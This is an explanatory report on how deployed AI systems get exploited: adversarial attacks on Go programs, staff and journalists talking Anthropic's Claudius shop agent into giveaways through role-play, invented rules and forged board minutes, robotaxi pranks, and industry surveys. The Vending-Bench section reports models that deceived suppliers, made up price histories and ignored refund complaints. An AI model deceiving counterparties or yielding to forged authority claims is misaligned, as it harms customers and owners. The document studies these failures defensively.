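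The handicap games show how strong the exploit is. The bot lost even when it started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent, human or machine. By contrast, when the leading professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026, apparently without using an exploit of this kind, he started with two extra stones.

Pelrine also adapted the attack to Leela Zero, another superhuman program, better than the adversary did. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won two thirds of his at 4,096 visits. The search settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but a person who understands the idea can use it without relying on the exact behavior of one program.

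Kellin Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, as quoted by Mezha.Media. Other people have used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt, according to Wang and colleagues. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) mentions a successful attempt by a 5 kyu player, well below expert level. This is a second-hand report of one attempt, so it is unclear how reliably an average club player could win this way.

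A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* correctly objected that the humans were carrying out a strategy found by a large training run. The training took about 2,200 days of graphics processor time, or 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in the three years that people had been playing KataGo. But once the researchers had found the strategy, anyone who read the published games could use it without repeating the search. The Dota 2 players in OpenAI's Arena, by contrast, had to work out a winning method for themselves.

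### Three attempts at a repair

Wu started repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours choosing positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and KataGo began 0.08% of its self-play games from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo network using search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. With a slightly different ring of stones, the adversary won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

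Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the error.

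They then trained new adversaries against each defence. The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the defending program.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
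| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, continued from earlier rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, without access to earlier rounds | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, the only one that didn't use a ring, the program needlessly gave up two stones in a place where a rule against repeating an earlier board position kept it from recapturing. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic attack, but the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to the adversary that used the larger ring.

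The nine rounds of training gave the most encouraging result. An adversary that hadn't taken part in them won 81% of its games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, so the program might have been hard for an outsider to beat when it searched more. But the adversary that had trained through all nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The training also weakened the program at normal Go, where it lost 66% of its games to the version from before the repairs.

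Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to beat known attacks. The defender seems to need separate training for each new ring, although a person who knows how to stop one can stop them all. Someone repairing a program therefore needs a way to find attacks with less computing.

The transformer played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, which had also left OpenAI's 2017 bot unprepared for creep pulling.

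Pelrine could still win by playing the attacks himself. Against the KataGo network of December 2023, he needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying one cyclic attack at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo wasn't searching ahead, and it failed at 256 and 512 visits.

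*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit behind much of this research, concludes that Wu's repair made attacks harder but was incomplete. It is less certain how well a current version of KataGo would resist them, because KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, the date of the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Its developers have also recently added support for transformers, but the transformer result gives little reason to expect that this alone will fix the problem.

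KataGo is still a standard opponent. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, uses version 1.18.2 with a network of the same design as the ones that lost in 2023 and 2024. But its games start from positions that favour the agent and give the agent at most eight moves, far too few to build and surround a ring, so they don't test whether the repair works.

### Does it matter outside Go?

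These defeats did no harm beyond, at most, some lost rating points for the people who ran the bots. The case matters because it shows that a system can be far better than any human at its task and still be exploitable, which many people might not expect. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since the whole task in Go is to withstand an opponent who can only place stones or pass. If superhuman skill didn't protect KataGo, it can't be assumed to protect a system that faces more varied opponents.

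The human wins also suggest that attackers can search for a weakness in a program that is free to download, then use it against a similar one that its owner keeps private. People beat FineArt, which is private, with a trick that researchers had found by attacking KataGo. The same method could work against commercial products that share an open model's weaknesses. Go programs may be especially vulnerable to it, because most of the top ones learned in much the same way.

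The win rates themselves are almost no evidence of how vulnerable other systems are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and other training methods have produced strong poker and Stratego programs that may be harder to exploit. The attackers could also try as often as they wanted. Pelrine could lose 20 games and start another, whereas a bank would probably block an account after far fewer failed attempts at fraud.

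A person supervising KataGo could also have saved the game, because the danger was on the board for dozens of moves and a weak amateur would have known what to do. Tseng and colleagues consider a program not robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would consistently do much better. Human supervision could catch this sort of mistake in systems that work slowly enough for someone to step in. It would help much less in automated trading, one of the applications Wang and colleagues worry about, because the loss may be complete before anyone has checked.

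## AI shopkeepers talked into giveaways

An AI agent with a budget can lose money when someone tricks it. In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with whatever he said, then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe. The bot agreed and called it a legally binding offer. The bot could only write messages and couldn't complete a sale, so he never got the car. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a language model ran a real shop, and customers who talked it into a bad deal could take the goods home.

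### A month in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online, kept notes and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

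Customers got discounts mostly by asking for them. Claudius gave out many discount codes when customers pressed it on Slack, then let many other people use those discounts to lower the prices it had quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

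An employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others joined in. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop lost money overall, and its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below cost.

Claudius also made mistakes that nobody tricked it into. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic doesn't separate losses due to bad management from losses due to persuasion, so the fall in the shop's balance overstates how much it lost to persuasion.

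Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its training had apparently prepared it to handle dangerous requests much better than haggling.

### Better tools and a boss

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase, describes how the company then changed the shop step by step. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic did not train the model for shopkeeping or add special defences against manipulation.

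Claudius also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for every one it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $10 item costs as much as four 25% discounts on it, so the extra refunds and credits offset some of the saving.

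Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits the new procedures and tools, and suspects that the shop started making money despite its chief executive. It also says that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. This makes the 80% figure hard to interpret, because fewer requests would have meant fewer discounts even if Claudius had been just as willing to grant them. The share of requests granted would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

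Employees found other ways to manipulate Claudius. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius accepted the claim and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to reinstate Seymour.

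An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. At 80 cents, the highest price Seymour had found, the shop would have owed only $60. But a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and neither agent noticed the problem. Seymour cancelled the plan when another employee pointed it out. Since both agents ran on the same model, Seymour was poorly suited to catching Claudius's mistakes.

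### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. Joanna Stern, a Journal columnist, described the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine had no locks or sensors, and Stern stocked it herself. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

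The first version, again running on Sonnet 3.7, followed the rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. It declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging for goods, so it set every price to zero.

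Around the same time, it approved buying a live fish, several bottles of wine and, for "marketing purposes", a PlayStation 5. All of them were soon given away. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either the limit wasn't enforced or a person let the order through.

By then, Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red, according to Stern. PYMNTS reports this as the final result, but Stern was describing the first version, and the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. An earlier Slashdot headline about the trial puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The final figure is therefore uncertain, though nobody disputes that the journalists got nearly all the stock for free.

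After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It refused price cuts and special orders until Long came back with forged documents. One was a PDF purporting to prove that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. Another was the minutes of an invented board meeting, at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

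Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with instructions and conversation. This could explain why it gave in after 140 messages about the Soviet Union. The explanation is less convincing for the forged minutes, since Claudius had accepted an election result on one person's word in the Anthropic office. Showing the same PDF to a fresh copy of Claudius would have tested the explanation, but neither company reports doing so. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, said this model had fewer guardrails than the models available to Claude's ordinary users. He praised the journalists as the most eloquent testers he had seen and regarded everything that broke as something to fix.

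The second version illustrates the gap between average and worst-case performance. Much the same setup had mostly stopped losing money in Anthropic's offices, where many customers by then just wanted a snack, but it gave away its stock in the newsroom because a few customers were determined to break it.

### Why arguing works on a fixed model

The journalists changed Claudius's context but not its parameters, as people had done with Grok. A human shopkeeper can look around and see that the shop isn't in a Moscow basement, but Claudius had only text, and after 140 messages much of it was about being a Soviet vending machine.

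The forged minutes were a cleverer tactic because they made it look as if Claudius's owner now wanted something else. Claudius might have refused a request to disobey its owner, but an agent that tries hard to follow its owner's wishes is vulnerable to anyone who can convincingly misreport them.

Like a chatbot that finds a single web page on an obscure subject, Claudius also had no easy way to check the claim, unless it could ask Andon Labs. Its instructions in the original office setup said it could ask Andon Labs questions for free, and if that was also true in the newsroom, one message would have exposed the forgery. Claudius couldn't rely on its sense of what was plausible either, because a newspaper that lets an AI run its snack machine, under an AI boss named Seymour Cash, might well have a board that votes for fun.

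Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions as if it were "a friend who just wants to be nice". That would explain the discounts and the free cubes, but it doesn't really explain why Claudius passed up $100 for Irn-Bru. This is a guess, because Anthropic didn't compare Claudius with a model trained differently.

A large group of customers also gets many tries. Suppose 70 people make 20 attempts each, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

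$$1 - 0.999^{1400} \approx 0.75$$

An AI shopkeeper that refuses 99.9% of bad requests will still probably grant one eventually. If that request is to set all prices to zero, every customer benefits, including those who never tried to persuade it.

### What an ordinary till would have refused

Human shop assistants are gullible too, so shops don't rely on their judgement alone. A till can block sales below a set price unless a manager enters a code, and a junior employee's company card has a spending limit. Claudius, however, could change the checkout prices without approval, and most of its famous failures happened only because it made a bad decision and no control was in place to stop it.

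| What happened | What persuaded the agent | A control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold below cost | Customers' requests | A minimum price in the checkout software |
| PlayStation bought | A marketing argument | A spending limit that the payment system enforces |
| All prices cut to zero | An invented rule, then forged minutes | Letting only named people change pricing policy |
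| Employee "elected" chief executive | One colleague's word | Letting only the owner appoint managers |
| Onion contract drafted | An engineer's proposal | Human approval for any new kind of contract |

The control has to be outside the conversation, such as a price floor in the settings of a checkout program, which nobody can talk into ignoring it. At Anthropic, Seymour told Claudius that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%, but this was a message from one language model to another, and a later message could overrule it.

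A control also has to cover every way money can leave the shop. Refunds and store credits rose when Seymour reduced discounts, and a minimum price wouldn't have prevented them. Cases like the onion contract are harder to prevent, because a shop can't write a rule in advance for every odd proposal. It can require a person to approve anything unusual, but the owner then saves little by using an agent if customers make many such proposals.

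Anthropic left out many of these controls because it wanted to see how the model would act with autonomy, so the giveaways are good evidence about the model's judgement but poor evidence of what a careful retailer would lose. Online shops already let software haggle. Fortune (2024) reported that a London software engineer got 8% off a mattress by negotiating with Nibble, a chatbot built for bargaining, and a shop can plan for discounts of that size.

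### Stronger models in 2026

Agents in 2026 seem harder to talk into giveaways, though the evidence is thin. In April, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. A customer told Axios that he had tried and failed to "gaslight" Luna into revealing its margins and to bargain over a $75 hoodie (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

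Before a Fortune conference in June, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. One of them had Claude write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to buy firearms and marijuana, but this is weaker evidence of progress, since the first Claudius had refused sensitive items too. Vendo struggled more with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the conference.

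Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the machine at Anthropic now did so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. But his company builds such agents, and the machine's regular customers had already lost interest in tricking it. One rejected letter and one failed attempt to haggle don't show that Vendo or Luna could go three weeks with 70 journalists without being talked into giveaways.

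Luna has lost money anyway. Its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter saw no other customers when they arrived, and blamed the loss on revenue far below the cost of running the AI. A shop with hardly any customers is also a poor test of whether customers can exploit it. In September, Andon Labs also began offering other companies the software behind its businesses, with access to email, phones and banking. Owners with less experience of these failures may soon have to decide which controls to add.

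Simulations give more precise numbers but a less realistic test. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models turned $500 into averages of $9,235 to $14,428. All three also deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Models can evidently learn to drive a hard bargain rather than just try to please, sometimes at the expense of honest customers. But Petersson himself told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that simulations miss how agents behave under real economic and social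 pressure.

Too much suspicion can also reduce profits. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the same simulation in November 2026. It recognized the test, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly, so distrust may not explain the whole result. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the simulation includes suppliers who cheat.

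## Robotaxis and traffic maps misled by people in the street

Journalists could convince Claudius that it was in a Moscow basement because text was its only source of information. A robotaxi has cameras and other sensors, but anyone in the street can change what they detect. Someone who does this is the closest real equivalent of the attacker in Gleave and colleagues' robot simulations. That attacker couldn't edit the victim's data and had to act in front of the victim.

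### Cones on the bonnet

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, publicized a way to stop driverless taxis. California's Public Utilities Commission was about to vote on letting Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, expand their robotaxi services in the city. In a video quoted in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), the group told people to find a traffic cone, make sure the car was empty and gently place the cone on its bonnet.

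The car then flashed its orange lights and stopped moving. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that it couldn't leave until a technician came to reset it. Members of the group told Mission Local (2023) that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. A reporter watched them stop three cars in one evening, and on their best night that week they stopped about ten.

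How the cars' software interpreted the cone is less clear. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), Waymo said this was incorrect but gave no other explanation, and neither company answered when journalists asked why cones work. The software may have recognized a cone and applied a rule about closed roads. Or it may have detected an object directly in front of the windscreen and stopped the car, in which case a bucket would have worked just as well. Trying a bucket would have helped to settle this, but the group had chosen cones because they made a funny picture.

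Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR in a report carried by KQED that software can make driverless cars as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, ordinary objects can make them stop or swerve when the road is safe. Wan's research used open-source data, so it supports this explanation for driverless cars in general but can't confirm it for Cruise's or Waymo's.

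Cruise said the cones had little impact on its fleet. That is plausible, since Cruise and Waymo ran about 400 cars between them at night, and ten cars is 2.5% of that. But a car stopped in the middle of a street holds up everyone behind it. The city's transport agency had complained about robotaxis blocking buses and emergency vehicles, but it refused to endorse anything that would disable more robotaxis. The group tried to put cones only on empty cars, but dark windows made it hard to see inside. One Waymo turned out to have a passenger, who swore at them.

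Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would notify the police of any interference with its cars. Safe Street Rebel replied that California defines vandalism as maliciously damaging, destroying or defacing property, and that a gently placed cone does none of these. But another law, quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent. ILRC's *VC 10852*, a legal note, cites court decisions that "tamper" can mean "interfere with" and that opening the door of an unlocked car counts as tampering. Coning was therefore probably a misdemeanour, though the police don't seem to have tested this. Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* (2023) reports that a police spokesperson knew of no arrests or other police action.

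The commission approved the expansion on 10 August. Cruise told Carlist that coning became much rarer afterward because the protest had been tied to the vote. If so, the drop is not evidence that either company had fixed the problem.

### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In early 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand smartphones through the city, including past Google's office. Each phone had its own SIM card and was using Google Maps for navigation, and Maps showed traffic jams on streets that were nearly empty. *Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020) describes this as turning a green street red on the map. *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* (Technology Decisions) reports that Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Maps had shown the crowd as a traffic jam.

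Google estimates traffic partly from the phones of people who have location services switched on. As NDTV explains, if many phones are moving slowly along a stretch of road, Maps marks it as congested. The simplest way to do this would be to average their speeds:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the speed of phone $i$, and $n$ is the number of phones on that stretch. Weckert walked at 3 to 6 km/h. If cars normally travel at 50 km/h on a street, 99 phones moving at 5 km/h bring the average down to a tenth of the usual speed. Maps then shows a jam and may reroute other drivers.

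According to Android Authority, Weckert found that the jam vanished if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed. One car at 50 km/h would have raised a plain average only from 5 to 5.45 km/h. Google's software apparently gave the fast car much more weight, which makes sense because nobody can drive at 50 km/h through a real jam. The trick also failed whenever the cart stood still, perhaps because a cluster of motionless phones could be people in a café.

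Weckert therefore needed a street with hardly any traffic, which left few drivers to divert. He spent an hour or two at each spot and thought he had changed the real traffic, but Street Art Utopia's *99 Smartphones On A Wagon Creates 'Traffic Jams' on Google Maps* (2022) quotes him calling this a "subjective feeling". Residents might still use the method to try to keep drivers from cutting through their quiet street, but they would have to walk up and down it all day.

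Google replied that it loved seeing creative uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". It added that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Faking a Traffic Jam on Google Maps With 99 Spare Phones* (2020). Google more or less conceded with this joke that the trick worked, but it didn't say how much of the traffic estimate comes from a learned model. A hand-written formula could have made the same mistake. The trick worked because one person could supply data that appeared to come from many, as with a link farm.

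### Fifty taxis in a dead end

One evening in July 2025, about 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and ordered Waymos at the same time. Riley Walz, the software engineer who organized the prank, revealed it that October. He called it the first "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests. Hoodline (2025) places the street near Coit Tower, while SFist (2025) suggests it might be near the Presidio.

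The Waymo cars queued up and waited about ten minutes, but nobody got in, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, about $250 in all. Fortune (2026) reports that it also stopped offering rides to anyone until the next morning, though Bedigan (2025) says this affected only the immediate area.

The failure was in dispatch, the process that assigns cars to customers, not in the cars' sensors. Each order was genuine and reasonable on its own, and each car found the right address, but together the orders sent far too many cars to a street with only one way out. Waymo could prevent this by limiting how many cars head for one street at once, whether or not its dispatch software is learned.

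The limit would have to allow for real crowds. Walz guessed that his prank was much like the end of a big concert, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*. Robotaxis have also caused congestion without a prank. KQED describes dozens of them clogging a residential cul-de-sac by 2023, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymos made the holiday traffic in San Francisco worse.

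### Crosswalk chicken

One person can stop a robotaxi just by standing in front of it. Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, anticipated this before robotaxis were common. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a driver play something similar at a crossing without traffic lights, since each wants to go first but neither wants a collision. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver but steps out in front of a self-driving car. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that the pedestrian knows the car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will follow the law.

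A simple calculation shows why this knowledge matters so much. Let $p$ be the chance that the car fails to stop, $t$ the benefit of crossing now instead of waiting, and $H$ the harm of being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,t > pH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{t}{t+H}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose being hit is a million times as bad as having to wait. A pedestrian should then step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below about one in a million. Stepping out in front of a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times is far too dangerous, but it is safe enough with a robotaxi that fails once in 10 million. The more reliably a car stops, the more easily pedestrians can take advantage of it.

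In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in this way in 2050. His model suggests that the change could help turn city neighbourhoods over to pedestrians, but also that slow journeys could put people off self-driving cars.

His argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless, and The Drive points out that they may wait to cross if they can't. Telling them apart has been easy in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars have spinning sensors on their roofs and Safe Street Rebel's members could spot a driverless car from 60 feet away. The bigger obstacle is that human drivers use the same streets, so a pedestrian who trusts a Waymo to stop still has to worry about the car in the next lane.

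### What people did in 2025 and 2026

People test whether robotaxis will stop. Carscoops' *Don't Play Chicken With A Tesla Cybercab* (2026) covers a person who jumped in front of Tesla's robotaxi in September 2026. The behaviour isn't new. Herger (2026) recalls in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, already had a series of videos of people doing this to driverless cars.

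Some incidents are much more serious. Barmann reports that vandalism of a Waymo in 2026 left the passenger "helpless and in grave danger". A human driver might try to edge through the crowd or reverse away. If the car won't drive towards people, the passenger can be trapped for as long as someone stands in its way, unless they get out among the attackers.

The pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model want to cross the road sooner, whereas Walz's friends wanted a laugh and the vandals attacked the car. The reports confirm that people will exploit a robotaxi's caution but give little evidence that this caution is changing how people cross the street. News outlets don't report on someone stepping out a second earlier than they used to. Researchers could film a busy crossing and compare how often people step out in front of Waymos and in front of other cars.

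Relying on a robotaxi to stop every time would also be unwise. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco in August 2026, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Her father thought it had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it wouldn't have hit her.

### Why bolder cars could be worse

Gleave and colleagues' simulated runner fell over because its training hadn't prepared it for what it saw. A robotaxi that stops for someone in the road is responding correctly to a real person, as its makers intend. Better perception would leave this weakness in place and make it safer to exploit, because the car would be even less likely to miss the person.

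The cones are a mixed case because the cars probably used learned perception to detect them, but stayed put because of what looks like a deliberate safety rule. A narrow fix seems possible, since a cone on the bonnet can't be marking a hole in the road ahead. But a car that ignored the cone might drive off while the person who put it there was still in front, or drop it in traffic.

A car that responded less to cones in general would be far more dangerous. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 in May 2026 when it came to a construction zone. He said it "went through the cones and then sped up", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), and police followed it. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports that in November another Waymo tried to get round police cars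 that were deliberately slowing traffic. Both incidents show how a car can behave when it is not cautious enough, though there is no sign that Waymo had made its cars less cautious in response to pranks.

Hitting someone is far worse than stopping for nothing. Suppose it is 100,000 times as bad. The car should then stop whenever the chance that someone is in its path is above about 1 in 100,000. Most of those stops will be unnecessary, and pranksters can cause more of them, but a company that raised the threshold to thwart pranksters would put everyone else at risk. Maclean's reports that Volvo and Google promised to accept responsibility for collisions involving their vehicles, which also gives them a strong reason to build cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians.

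Stopping can be dangerous or disruptive, however. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars, some of whom needed months off work. San Francisco's fire chief told the Washington Post in 2023 that her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis in just over a year, and that some had blocked fire engines. Staying put may also be the most dangerous option for a passenger when vandals surround the car.

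Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo's data suggest its cars cause significantly fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is an average over all its driving. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) asks what a robotaxi will do when the street gets unruly, even if it is safer than a person under normal conditions. A remote human operator could decide when a car under attack may move, though the car would still be barred from hitting anyone. This would help only if the operator responded quickly and the car had somewhere to go.

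Companies can also deter people without changing how their cars drive. Waymo could charge more than $5 to someone who repeatedly orders cars without boarding them, and a robotaxi's cameras can record anyone who blocks it. Safe Street Rebel called the cars a "surveillance nightmare", and its members wore masks when they went out with their cones.

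## How common such exploits are

Most of the cases so far became known because they were funny or embarrassing, or because researchers chose to study them. They show that people can exploit deployed systems through ordinary use, but not that it happens often. To measure how often, researchers have questioned the people who build such systems, examined the records of a working phishing detector and counted published incidents. These studies found few clear attacks, but all three methods would miss many exploits.

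### What practitioners reported

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. Ten were cybersecurity firms, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for security. It went through a list of attacks and asked which would affect the organization most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose theft of a model, but only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organization could pick only one.)

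The team thought poisoning might have ranked as the most feared attack because of Tay's fame. One financial technology company that used machine learning to suggest products said it was worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". If the team is right, poisoning ranked first partly because of Tay, although nobody has established that Tay was poisoned.

The interviews covered what organizations feared rather than what had happened to them. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with everyday phishing and malware.

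In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of them did not describe an attack on machine learning.

| What the 24 described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
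| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

That leaves five people, or 3.6% of the sample, and even this figure overstates how common such exploits were. Two of the evasion reports were about self-driving cars misreading images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which members of the public couldn't have done. The only clear case of exploitation through ordinary use came from recruitment, where users spammed a system to improve their job search.

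The survey probably missed some exploits too. One participant, answering a later question about a different attack, mentioned that users tested comments to see which ones set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned. None of the three evasion reports describes this. Perhaps people who run such filters consider it routine and don't think of it as circumvention.

The 3.6% also can't be applied to companies in general. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Only about 50 of the 139 worked for organizations that had used models in production for at least a year, and customers can't exploit a model that hasn't been released.

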